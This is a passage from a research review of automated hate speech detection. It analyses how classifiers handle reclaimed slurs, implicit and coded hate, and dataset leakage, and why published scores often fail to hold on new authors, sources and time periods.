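All three systems in the table handled swearing almost perfectly, so they had learned that a swear word alone is weak evidence of hate, but not that the same is true of reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves as friendly or proud terms. The last two rows cover counterspeech, in which someone answers or condemns hate speech. One interviewee had complained that people who quote an abuser in order to call them out "get picked up by the system". The systems did worst on sentences that negate a hateful statement, since these contain a group's name next to a phrase such as "deserves to die".

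The results for individual slurs closely reflect the training labels. The BERT model trained on the 2017 data correctly classified every reclaimed use of a common sexist slur and 89.5% of reclaimed uses of the "a" variant of the n-word, but it misclassified every reclaimed use of two forms of a homophobic slur. The model trained on Founta and colleagues' data misclassified every reclaimed use of the "a" variant, which fits Sap and colleagues' finding that this variant had the highest weight for "hateful" in that dataset.

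The percentages don't measure how often a system fails on a real platform, because sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die" are much rarer there than in the tests. Röttger and colleagues also gave the rare hateful tweets extra weight when they trained the BERT models, which makes false alarms more likely. HateCheck did not include a feature-based classifier, but a linear model, which adds up word weights, would be unlikely to succeed where BERT failed. BERT can process "deserves to die" differently when "no" comes earlier in the sentence, while a linear model needs a feature for the whole combination.

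### How much do the remedies help?

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the training data by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that mentioned the affected groups, enough to bring the share of toxic examples for each term down to the overall average. Short comments were more often toxic than long ones, so the team balanced each range of lengths separately. They assumed the articles were harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5%.

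The false positive equality difference fell 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.7, so the choice of passages mattered. The measure is a sum over 51 terms and cannot exceed 51 for a single model, which suggests that the published figures add together the ten copies that Dixon and colleagues trained of each model. If so, the average gap between one term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. The method takes little work and feature-based classifiers could use it too, but somebody has to list the terms in advance. It is also less suited to words such as "black" and "white", which have many unrelated uses.

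Sap and colleagues tried to improve the labels. They asked crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets, and told some workers the likely dialect of each tweet and others the likely race of its author. Without this information, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. The figure was 33.1% for workers told the likely dialect and 30.1% for those told the likely race.

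It is unclear how much of this change came from workers understanding the tweets better. The instructions also told them that certain words are harmless in African American English, and some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

Raising the threshold is the simplest remedy. But Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that making a system less sensitive to protect speakers of a dialect also leaves those speakers less protected from abuse.

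Other proposals come without measurements of their effect. Davidson and colleagues recommend collecting tweets with a shorter, more precise word list. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding training examples modelled on the tests a system fails, but warn that these examples could introduce new biases. According to the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, every published method for removing bias had some effect in its own study, but differences between the studies make it hard to tell which works best.

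### Do current models make the same mistakes?

Many recent systems flag posts that are not hateful. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, and found that on average it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English. Sabadin and colleagues (2026) tested five open systems on HateCheck's English examples that resemble hate speech but are harmless, and the systems flagged between 26% and 61% of them.

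Reclaimed slurs remain especially difficult to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the groups concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with the majority judgement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on kappa and was lowest for the n-word. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, though its designers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots rather than posts like these.

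The low agreement is partly due to the labels. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who created the collection, found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that the annotators barely agreed with one another even though they belonged to the same group. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21 for the sexist slur, 0.15 for the homophobic one and 0.06 for the n-word. No system can agree closely with a majority that would often change if different members of the group had voted. But the labels don't fully explain WildGuard's low agreement, because it flags everything and so doesn't distinguish between the posts.

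With language models, a designer can try to correct these errors by adding an instruction, which was not possible with older classifiers. Chance and Chang gave the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, which improved GPT-4o's performance but worsened Llama 3's. For ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, they added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language is allowed. Its F1 on reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the average score it gave fell for derogatory posts (by 0.06) as well as for reclaimed ones (by 0.13), so adding the sentence had largely the same effect as raising the threshold.

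Information about the speaker seems to help more. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2025) gave models a hate speech policy and simulated posts that varied the slur, the user's demographics and other details, and compared the models' decisions with those of 1,854 people. The larger models adjusted their decisions to the context and came close to human judgement, but biases about particular words and groups remained, mainly in smaller models. An earlier version of the study, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that GPT-4o recognised norms about who may use a reclaimed slur.

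GPT-4o did much worse in Chance and Chang's test, where it saw only the text. The studies differ in other ways, but the lack of information about the speaker is a likely reason, and it would limit a newer model too. A study by Fasching and Lelkes includes the example "All [slur] are great people", according to the Annenberg School for Communication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation system from Mistral treated slurs as harmful even in such sentences, while other systems tended to judge the sentences by their positive sentiment. Either answer could be right, depending on whether the writer belongs to the group the slur targets.

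## Which hateful posts do the classifiers miss?

The weights that make a classifier flag friendly uses of a slur also make it miss hate speech that contains no slur. If no word in a post has a large positive weight, the total stays below zero and the classifier labels the post as not hateful. This happened with the call to expel a group in the invented example.

Implicit hate is hate expressed through stereotype, insinuation or code. Training sets contain too little of it because most researchers found their posts by searching for offensive terms. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) calculated that swear words appear in about 70% of the hateful tweets in Davidson and colleagues' corpus and 74% of those in Founta and colleagues' corpus. Ribeiro and colleagues, who also sampled users with no hateful keywords in their tweets, found that hateful users swore more than normal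 users but used fewer words related to hate, anger and violence.

### Hate without hateful words

To collect implicitly hateful tweets, ElSherief and colleagues downloaded 4.7 million tweets that American hate groups had posted or shared between 2015 and 2017. They kept tweets with words typical of each group's ideology, then removed any that Davidson and colleagues' classifier labelled offensive or that contained a term from Hatebase or a list of swear words. Crowd workers judged 4,909 of the remaining tweets implicitly hateful, 933 explicitly hateful and 13,291 not hateful.

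Three trained research assistants sorted the implicit tweets into six categories, and the team later added more examples of the rarer ones. The last column gives the share of each category's test tweets that the team's best model, a version of BERT, classified as not hateful.

| Category | What the tweets do | Tweets | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Present white people as the real victims of racism | 1,538 | 29.6% |
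| Incitement | Celebrate a hate group's unity, power or ideology | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Link a group with crime or terrorism, or deny the Holocaust | 1,133 | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | Imply that one group is worth less than another | 863 | 12.3% |
| Irony | Demean a group through sarcasm or jokes | 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | Threaten a group's safety, rights or opportunities | 666 | 5.5% |

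One of the inferiority tweets reads "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." Its bag-of-words features include "best", "places" and "live", which are just as common in articles about moving house. Word-pair features add "majority white", which also occurs in census reports. No feature represents the insinuation that other places are worse because of who lives there.

Open calls for exclusion use ordinary political vocabulary. Most of the words in the tweet "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" are common in debates about immigration policy. A higher weight on "immigration" would help catch this tweet, but it would also flag posts that argue for more immigration.

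An ironic post can mean something different from what it literally says. One tweet expressed mock horror that Disney would be "forced into hiring Americans". It names no minority and insults nobody. To recognise the hostility, a reader has to know that the group behind it was really complaining about Disney hiring people who are not white.

ElSherief and colleagues tested how well several systems separate implicit hate from harmless tweets. The first two systems in the table were not trained on this dataset.

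| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' classifier | 39.9 | 48.6 | 43.8 |
| Perspective | 50.1 | 61.3 | 55.2 |
| Support vector machine, n-grams | 61.4 | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| Support vector machine, TF-IDF | 59.5 | 68.8 | 63.9 |
| Support vector machine, word embeddings | 56.5 | 65.3 | 60.6 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 66.0 | 68.9 |
| BERT with extra paraphrased examples | 67.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 |

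Judging by the published accuracy figures, about 36% of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 53. Davidson and colleagues' classifier scored lower than that, and Perspective scored only slightly higher. The test put Davidson and colleagues' classifier at a disadvantage, though, because the team that prepared the data had used the classifier to filter the tweets and had removed the slurs it relies on.

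The support vector machine with n-grams came within six points of the best neural model, which is surprisingly close for a method that cannot represent insinuation. It probably learned which subjects hate groups often discuss. BERT seems to have relied partly on subject matter too, since it flagged too many tweets containing words such as "Jew" and "Black" and associated ordinary discussion of diversity with white grievance.

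The low miss rates for irony and threats are probably underestimates. The team at first found only 134 ironic tweets and 57 threats, so they used BERT to pick out likely examples from unlabelled tweets and added others from two existing datasets. They acknowledged that tweets chosen this way might be easier to classify.

ElSherief and colleagues also examined 100 hateful tweets that their best model missed. In 25 of them, the hate depended on how the writer presented a person or group, as in a headline about "three Muslims convicted". Another 19 depended on an unstated connection between parts of the text, as in "I like him and he's white". Coded symbols and irony each accounted for 15. Adding information from two knowledge bases did not help. With one of them, ConceptNet, which BullySpace extended, F1 fell from 70.4 to 69.3.

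### Sentences that depend on their neighbours

de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, labelled 9,916 individual sentences from the forum Stormfront. They judged 1,119 of them hateful. Another 168 got the label "relation", which means that they were hateful only in combination with the sentences next to them.

In one such post, the writer calls something the most disgusting thing they have seen in a year, says in the next sentence that a woman looks as if she has "some African blood", and says in a third that this is wrong. No single sentence is clearly an attack on a group, but together they describe African ancestry as disgusting. A classifier that processes one sentence at a time cannot connect them. Even for the whole post, a bag of words does not record what "disgusting" refers to.

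The annotators could read the whole post and open earlier posts in the conversation. They needed earlier posts for 22.7% of the hateful sentences and 8% of the others, usually to understand slang or find out whom an insult targeted. In one sentence the classifiers missed, the writer said that "they" now just needed to feed, educate and police themselves. The conversation showed that "they" were people of African origin, but the same sentence could be a harmless remark about somebody else. In another missed sentence, the writer told readers where to find "hoax of the 20th century" for free. To recognise this as Holocaust denial, a classifier needs historical knowledge or enough training examples with the same phrase.

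de Gibert and colleagues trained a support vector machine with a bag of words on a balanced set of about 2,000 sentences. Its accuracy was 74% when they left out the sentences that had required extra context, and 71% when they included them. A neural network fell from 78% to 73%. With only about 400 test sentences, the three-point drop amounts to roughly 12 sentences and could be due to chance. The researchers also left the "relation" sentences out of both tests, so the annotators' requests for context are better evidence of how often it matters.

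### Code words

In September 2016, some Twitter users began replacing the names of ethnic and religious groups with ordinary words, many of them the names of internet companies. They used "Skype" for Jews and "Google" for black people, partly to avoid automatic detection. A word-based classifier trained before then had either no weight for "Skype" or one learned from tweets about video calls. Character strings, which help with disguised spellings, don't help here because the spelling is normal.

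Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, built a classifier for these tweets:

1. They searched for six known code words and collected over a million tweets from 23 September to 18 October 2016. About a quarter of a million were unique and in English.
2. They labelled randomly chosen tweets until they had similar numbers in each class, 1,048 hateful and 951 harmless. A tweet counted as hateful only if it used a code word and appeared to target a group. Tweets that used the code to confront racists counted as harmless.
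3. They reduced words to their dictionary forms, removed punctuation and very common or rare words, and recorded which of the remaining words each tweet contained.
4. They trained a linear support vector machine and tested it with ten-fold cross-validation.

The classifier found 873 of the 1,048 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 79%, and its precision and recall, averaged over the two classes, were both about 0.79.

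Ordinary and coded tweets contained the same code words, so the classifier had to tell them apart by their other words. The terms most strongly correlated with hate included "#altright", "gas", "white", "war" and "destroy". A tweet about calling one's mother on Skype is unlikely to contain any of them. Each correlation was weak, at most 0.15 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the classifier had to combine many terms.

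Preparing the text may have removed some of the best clues. In "the skypes", the article and the plural ending show that the word is a noun for a group of people, whereas in "I skype my mom" it is a verb. Removing common words deletes "the", and reducing words to their dictionary forms can remove the plural ending.

If only 5% of tweets with one of these words were hateful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 15%. The strongest clue was "#MAGA", a slogan from that year's presidential campaign, so some of what the classifier learned may have applied only to that autumn.

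Even recent language models can take a code word literally. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes French online communities that use "Suédois" (Swedes) as a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. GPT-4o-mini explained a post calling something "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes" as a comparison of prices. A human reader who did not know the code would probably make the same mistake.

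### Parentheses, numbers and emoji

Antisemitic users put triple parentheses, known as the "echo", around names to mark people as Jewish. If a program removes punctuation before it extracts features, a post with the echo has the same features as the same post without it. Magu and colleagues removed punctuation, although the triple parentheses were among the ten terms most strongly correlated with hate in their data.

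Keeping the punctuation would not be enough, because most people who type the symbol mean something else by it. Twitter's search service ignored special characters, so Arviv, Hanouna and Tsur (2021), in *It's a Thin Line Between Love and Hate*, looked for the symbol in a random 10% of the tweets from May and June 2016 and found it in 803,539. They then labelled 1,000 English-speaking users who had typed it at least three times. Only 170 used it hatefully, 55 were discussing or responding to the hateful use, and 775 meant something else, such as a hug or a broadcast. A rule that flagged all 1,000 users would have had a precision of 17%.

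Arviv and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the hateful users. It had an F1 of 0.61 when it used only a user's own tweets. Adding the tweets of people the user often mentioned, and the user's position in the network, raised this to 0.80. The published recall figures are consistent with a test set of 51 hateful users, of whom the best version found 36 and the text-only version about 31.

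Number codes cause similar difficulties. Qian, ElSherief and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Decipher Hate Symbols*, give the example "14 words", which refers to a white supremacist slogan. Many programs delete numbers or replace them all with one placeholder. If the program keeps "14" as a feature, it also occurs in ages, dates and football scores. The pair "14 words" is more specific, but it could also describe the length of a headline. Qian and colleagues instead trained neural networks to write out the meaning of a symbol from the tweet around it, using definitions from the website Urban Dictionary.

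An emoji is a single character, so a classifier can use it as a feature if the program keeps it. But the emoji has no character strings in common with the word it replaces, and the classifier has to learn its weight from scratch. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Hatemoji*, did not test feature-based classifiers, but their results show how badly stronger systems can fail. They wrote 3,930 short test cases and ran them through Perspective and several neural networks. This table gives the percentage that Perspective classified correctly, and the percentage for a network after one round of training on about 2,000 examples with emoji:

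| Test sentences | Correct label | Perspective | Network trained on emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji in place of the group's name | Hateful | 14 | 83 |
| Same sentences with the name written out | Hateful | 98 | 97 |
| Emoji in place of the name and the threat or insult | Hateful | 0 | 79 |
| Friendly emoji in place of a threatening verb | Harmless | 20 | 75 |
| Neutral remark about a group member, plus a negative emoji | Hateful | 73 | 99 |
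| Same remark without the emoji | Harmless | 35 | 45 |

Perspective depended heavily on the group's name. It missed most hate when an emoji replaced the name, and it flagged most friendly sentences that included the name. Its 73% in the fifth row is less impressive than it seems, because it flagged 65% of the same remarks without the emoji. Training on emoji examples greatly reduced the misses, but the retrained network still flagged more than half of the neutral remarks, such as "My new manager is a woman."

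### Why word lists go out of date

*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) points out that people invent new insults and give old words new meanings, so an outdated word list misses some hateful posts and flags some harmless ones. The change can be gradual or sudden. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) cites classifiers of opinions about vaccines whose performance fell by about 20% in early 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic changed what people were discussing.

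A new code word is easy to add to a list, but it usually keeps its ordinary meaning too. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) collected 21,263 terms from nine existing lists and looked for words that had gained a hateful or derogatory sense while keeping a neutral one, such as "snowflake". They required each word to occur both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in modern online posts. Their final lexicon has 19 words, with a total of 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory or hateful ones. A plain list has one entry per word, so it cannot separate these senses, and adding "snowflake" would also flag weather reports that use the word.

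Writers can also replace a code once it becomes well known. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) found a user of the social network Gab writing the word "echo" with the antisemitic meaning of the triple parentheses. A filter that looks for the parentheses would miss this post, and adding the word "echo" to the filter would also flag posts by musicians. Arviv and colleagues found that use of the parentheses also spread from the names of Jewish individuals to words such as "bankers" and "they", and in some cases to the names of other minorities.

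Adding words to a list therefore mostly postpones the problem. Someone has to notice each new word first, and the method works best for terms with no common harmless use. For other words, the classifier also needs features that describe the context, as Magu and colleagues' classifier had.

Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017), in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, tried to automate the search for words that are hateful only in some contexts. They trained word embeddings on text from an extremist community and compared its vocabulary with that of ordinary tweets. Some of the embeddings used typed dependencies, so that words with similar grammatical roles got similar vectors. In ordinary tweets, the nearest neighbours of "skypes" were other messaging services. In the extremist text, they included names for groups of people and the word "animals". They treated a word as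 a strong candidate for hate speech if it was more common in the extremist text than in ordinary tweets and at least one of its five nearest neighbours was a known hate term.

The search produced 55 strong candidates and 262 weaker ones. Taylor and colleagues present these as suggestions and did not test whether adding them improved a classifier. They showed that people can often infer a hidden meaning. About 50 volunteers rated texts containing ten selected words, without being told the words' coded meanings. According to the published scores for the extremist texts, the majority recognised all seven words used hatefully and misjudged one of the three that were not.

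Some new terms are easier to catch because they contain parts of old ones. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) had experts identify 1,401 in-group words from the misogynistic forum Incels, and 570 of these contained one of seven recurring word parts. A classifier that uses character strings as features can therefore detect some new words, but the word alone does not show whether a post is hateful, because members also use their slang to discuss harmless subjects.

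Language models can interpret many of these words if they are given examples, though someone still has to find the words and collect posts that use them. De Kock and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, to define words from the Incels forum. It defined 44.7% correctly without context and 90.3% correctly when the prompt also included detailed instructions and ten posts that used the word.

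It is harder to measure how quickly newer models go out of date. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from different years. GPT-4o's F1 for detecting hateful posts fell from 0.76 on 2017 posts to 0.60 on 2022 posts, which they interpret as a failure to keep up with changing language. But the published scores imply that the share of hateful posts in the test data fell from about 50% to 29%, and that GPT-4o found about 81% of the hateful posts in both years. Most of the drop in F1 therefore came from the lower share of hateful posts.

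A second experiment controlled for this by changing one word in each of 341 sentences. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced the word with a newly coined term or a new use of an existing word, keeping the meaning the same. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% of the sentences. Most of the new terms were unrelated to hate, so this measures how easily an unfamiliar word changes a model's label, not how often the model misses a new slur.

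*Cracking the Code* (2025) gave language models information about the types of coded language that writers use, which consistently improved detection of implicit hate in Chinese and English. These types probably change more slowly than the words, so a description of them should need updating less often than a word list.

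## Do the reported scores hold on other data?

Researchers usually test a classifier on posts from the same collection as its training posts. A good score shows that the classifier can label more posts from that collection, but may overstate how well it would detect hate speech elsewhere. This can happen because the same people may have written the training and test posts, or because the classifier may rely on topic words that appear with hate speech only in that collection. Other datasets may also define hate speech differently.

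### Recognising two accounts

In Waseem and Hovy's corpus, nine accounts wrote all 1,972 racist tweets. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) counted the tweets they could still retrieve and found that one account had written 1,915 racist tweets and no other had written more than eight. Two accounts had written over 70% of the sexist tweets.

Random ten-fold cross-validation puts about 190 tweets from the main racist account in each test fold and leaves more than 1,700 in the training data. The resulting score therefore doesn't show whether the classifier recognises racism or just one person's habits.

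In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) imagined a program that can only identify two accounts. It labels every tweet from one of them racist, every tweet from the other sexist, and everything else harmless. In their copy of the corpus, these accounts wrote 96% of the racist tweets and 44% of the sexist ones, which implies roughly these scores:

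| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sexist | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Neither | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The three F1 scores average 0.84. Arango and colleagues, who seem to have averaged differently, report 0.87. Waseem and Hovy's classifier with character n-grams reached 0.74, so a program that could recognize two users but had no information about racism or sexism would have scored higher.

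### Splitting the data by author

Arango and colleagues re-ran two systems that had some of the best published scores on this corpus. Badjatiya and colleagues used a neural network to learn word embeddings and then classified the tweets with decision trees, while Agrawal and Awekar used a neural network throughout. Both teams let test data leak into training. Badjatiya and colleagues learned their embeddings from the whole labelled corpus, including the test tweets and their labels. Agrawal and Awekar repeated each hateful tweet so that it appeared three times before they split the data, so about 99% of the hateful test tweets would have had an identical copy in the training folds.

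After correcting these mistakes, Arango and colleagues split the corpus so that no author appeared in both the training and test data. They made three such splits, each with at least 85% of every class in the training data, and averaged the results. They also tested the systems on HatEval, a set of 9,000 tweets that other researchers had labelled for hatred of women and immigrants. These are the macro-F1 scores:

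| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leak corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No shared authors | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| HatEval | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The last two rows come from a simpler task, because Arango and colleagues merged racism and sexism into one hateful class. The scores still fell by about 30 and 45 points when the training and test tweets came from different users. Agrawal and Awekar's system found only 3.5% of the hateful tweets by new users. Judging by the published precision and recall, about half of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that flagged nothing would have had a macro-F1 of about 32.

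This was a severe test. At least 85% of each class had to be in the training data, so the three most prolific hateful accounts all had to be there too, and the systems had to recognise hate from everybody else. But a platform would also need a classifier to recognise hate from users who weren't in its training data. Chaudhry and Lease's text-only classifier had also done far worse when they split the same corpus by user. Neither study tested Waseem and Hovy's own model, but it probably had the same weakness, since it used profile descriptions too.

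Arango and colleagues then tried to improve the training data by keeping at most 250 tweets per class from each user and adding the hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues' corpus. On HatEval, F1 for the hateful class rose from 21 to 53 for one system and from 22 to 62 for the other, which they took as evidence that how tweets are distributed among users matters.

The improvement is less convincing than it looks. About 42% of the HatEval tweets are hateful, so flagging every tweet gives an F1 of 59. The retrained systems wrongly flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets, and their precision was 45% and 48%, barely above the 42% expected from flagging at random. They may have learned to treat the vocabulary of Davidson and colleagues' corpus as hateful, since all the tweets from that corpus in their training data were hateful.

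### Football commentators

Separating the authors does not remove topic words. To find the words most closely tied to abuse in a dataset, Wiegand and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(w) = log [P(abusive | w) / P(abusive)]

P(abusive | w) is the share of posts containing word w that are abusive, and P(abusive) is the share of all posts that are abusive. The measure does not depend on how common a word is. If 35% of posts are abusive, a word that occurs only in abusive posts scores log(1/0.35), or about 1.05, whether it occurs in ten posts or a thousand.

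In Founta and colleagues' mostly random sample, the ten highest-ranked words were all slurs, swear words or insults. In Waseem and Hovy's corpus, they were "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". Many of the sexist tweets said that women should not be football commentators, and the corpus had few harmless tweets about football to balance them. In Warner and Hirschberg's data, "Hollywood" and the broadcaster "CBS" were among the most predictive words. In a Facebook dataset collected from pages on contentious subjects, common Arabic first names were strongly associated with abuse.

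Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText, a linear classifier that averages learned word vectors, on Waseem and Hovy's corpus. They then ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but at most 5% of the 500 were abusive, so its precision on this sample was at most about 7%.

The same weights had helped the classifier score well within the corpus. FastText's macro-F1 in cross-validation was 80.5. It fell to 74.7 when Wiegand and colleagues deleted 25 topic words, and to 76.3 when they instead deleted the 17 search terms. The score of 74.7 is still high, but they took the 25 words only from the 100 most predictive, and the classifier could still use other topic words and the habits of prolific authors.

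### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A classifier that depends on the peculiarities of one dataset should do worse on others. Wiegand and colleagues tested this with FastText on six datasets, after reducing all the labels to "abusive" and "not abusive". Three datasets started from a random sample and added posts likely to be abusive. The creators of the other three had chosen topics, keywords or pages in advance. Averaging their macro-F1 scores by sampling method gives this table:

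| Training data | Same dataset | Other datasets, mostly random | Other datasets, chosen topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly random | 86 | 77 | 62 |
| Chosen topics | 74 | 59 | 58 |

Classifiers trained on mostly random samples scored about nine points lower on other datasets of that kind. Those trained on samples chosen by topic scored around 15 points lower on other datasets of either kind. Training on Waseem and Hovy's corpus led to the largest drop in this second group, from 80.5 to an average of 58.4.

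The sampling method may be only part of the cause. In the mostly random datasets, 65% to 77% of the abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive terms, compared with 33% to 51% in the others. Swear words vary little between datasets, so a classifier that learned them from one can use them on another, while insinuation depends more on the subject.

In *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, Karan and Šnajder (2018) trained a linear support vector machine on single-word counts from each of nine datasets and tested each model on all nine. This table gives F1 for the abusive class on four of the datasets. The last row gives the F1 from flagging everything as abusive, assuming each test set has the same share of abuse as its whole dataset.

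| Training data | Newspaper comments | Fox News comments | Waseem and Hovy | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper comments | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Fox News comments | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| None (flag everything) | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

None of the 12 transfers clearly beat flagging every post. Some of these models may still rank abusive posts above harmless ones but have the wrong threshold for the new data. Karan and Šnajder did not test this. A designer could use a small labelled sample to correct the threshold, but not to correct the weights of words like "football".

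More training data did not make up for that data coming from a different source. The model trained on 143,614 Wikipedia comments scored 0.13 on Fox News comments, while a model trained on 1,069 Fox News comments scored 0.49. Burnap and Williams's models had failed in the same way, detecting almost no hate speech when tested on a different target group.

### When the labels disagree

A classifier can also score lower on other data because it correctly applies the definition it learned. Waseem and Hovy's criteria count any racist or sexist slur as hate speech, while Davidson and colleagues told their annotators that no word is hateful in itself. A classifier that applied Waseem and Hovy's rule perfectly would flag every friendly use of a slur in Davidson and colleagues' corpus, and each flag would be an error under that corpus's labels.

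Researchers usually merge labels to compare datasets, which changes what they are measuring. In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) merged hateful and offensive posts into one class and trained BERT models on four Twitter datasets. The model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 on Founta and colleagues' tweets, almost the same as the 0.93 reached by a model trained on the Founta dataset itself. The merged task is probably close to detecting slurs and swearing, so this result does not show that the model could separate hate speech from rudeness.

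Swamy and colleagues also used a model trained on OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets, to label the other datasets. It labeled 97% of Founta and colleagues' abusive tweets as offensive, but only 43% of Waseem and Hovy's sexist ones. Many of the sexist tweets are politely worded, so the OLID model may have missed them, but some would not count as offensive under OLID's definition.

Recent work still faces this problem. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) adapts classifiers from one dataset to another and reduces every dataset to "hate" and "not hate". In Davidson and colleagues' corpus, it counts a tweet as hate if most annotators chose "hate", or if most chose "offensive" and at least one chose "hate". Tweets of the second kind make up 69.8% of its hate examples. It leaves out the other offensive tweets, so the test no longer includes most of the posts that Davidson and colleagues' classifier had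 confused with hate speech. A score on this version therefore cannot be compared with theirs, even though both are reported under the same dataset name.

*PersonaHate* (2026), which trains models on synthetic posts, reports an F1 of 70.9% for one model on HateXplain and 89.8% on another benchmark. It describes this performance as relatively stable and notes that the benchmarks use different labelling schemes. Determining how much of the 19-point gap comes from the model would require the same posts labelled under both schemes.

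One way to deal with differing definitions is to separate the facts about a post from the final label. Girón and colleagues had a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group, and used the answers as features to train a small decision tree. This classifier scored lower than fine-tuned models on the dataset it was trained for, but its performance was more stable on other datasets.

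### Testing on later posts

Random splits also mix old and new posts, but a working classifier must label posts written after its training data. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) trained a bag-of-words logistic regression model on the earliest 70% of Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested it on the latest 15%. Its macro-F1 was 63, compared with 79 for a random split. The score did not fall on Founta and colleagues' tweets, which cover only ten days.

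Much of the loss came from viewers' tweets about the television show *My Kitchen Rules*. These appeared almost entirely in the later part of the corpus, so the classifier had hardly seen the contestants' names in training. The later tweets do not seem to have been inherently harder, since a general language model that had not been trained on the corpus scored 71 on them and 64 on the random test set. But a few accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets, so splitting by date probably also put many authors in only the training set or only the test set. The 16-point difference therefore does not measure only change over time.

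In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) trained a support vector machine to detect hate speech against immigrants, using Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017. They tested it on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets. F1 for the hate class fell from 0.54 in September 2018 to 0.26 in February 2019. Franzese and colleagues cite the study as evidence that classifiers get much worse as their training data ages.

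However, the share of hateful tweets in the samples also fell, from 32.5% in September to 8.6% in February. The published figures imply that the classifier found 60% of the hateful tweets in September and 69% in February, and wrongly flagged 30% and 35% of the non-hateful tweets. If 32.5% of the February tweets had been hateful, February's error rates would have given an F1 of about 0.57, slightly higher than in September. F1 therefore fell because hate speech was rarer in the February sample, not because the classifier had become worse at recognising it.

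Comparing two classifiers on the same month avoids this problem, and in this comparison newer training data helped. A support vector machine trained only on the five preceding months scored 0.33 in February, against 0.26 for the one trained on the older tweets. The classifier trained on newer data found fewer hateful tweets (45%) but wrongly flagged only about 12% of the harmless ones.

### Does a classifier have to work anywhere else?

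A platform could reasonably argue that its classifier's performance on other data matters little, because the classifier only has to apply the platform's own policy to its own users' posts. Platforms have different rules, so no single classifier can apply all of them correctly. Karan and Šnajder's results also support collecting a small set of labelled posts from the platform itself rather than borrowing a large set from elsewhere.

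Outside data can still supplement a platform's own. Karan and Šnajder gave each word one weight shared by two datasets and an extra weight for each, so that "moron" could count as abusive everywhere and "fruit" only where people use it as an insult. This raised F1 on Waseem's 2016 dataset from 0.68 to as much as 0.73, but most gains were smaller and the newspaper classifier got worse.

The published scores are still in doubt despite this reply. FastText flagged 70% of the tweets about football, even though they came from the same platform as its training data. Waseem and Hovy's corpus represents 17 search terms and a few prolific accounts rather than Twitter as a whole, so a high score on it does not show that a classifier would work across Twitter. A platform's users, topics and rules also change. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) observes that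 a deployed model rarely receives only posts that resemble its training data.

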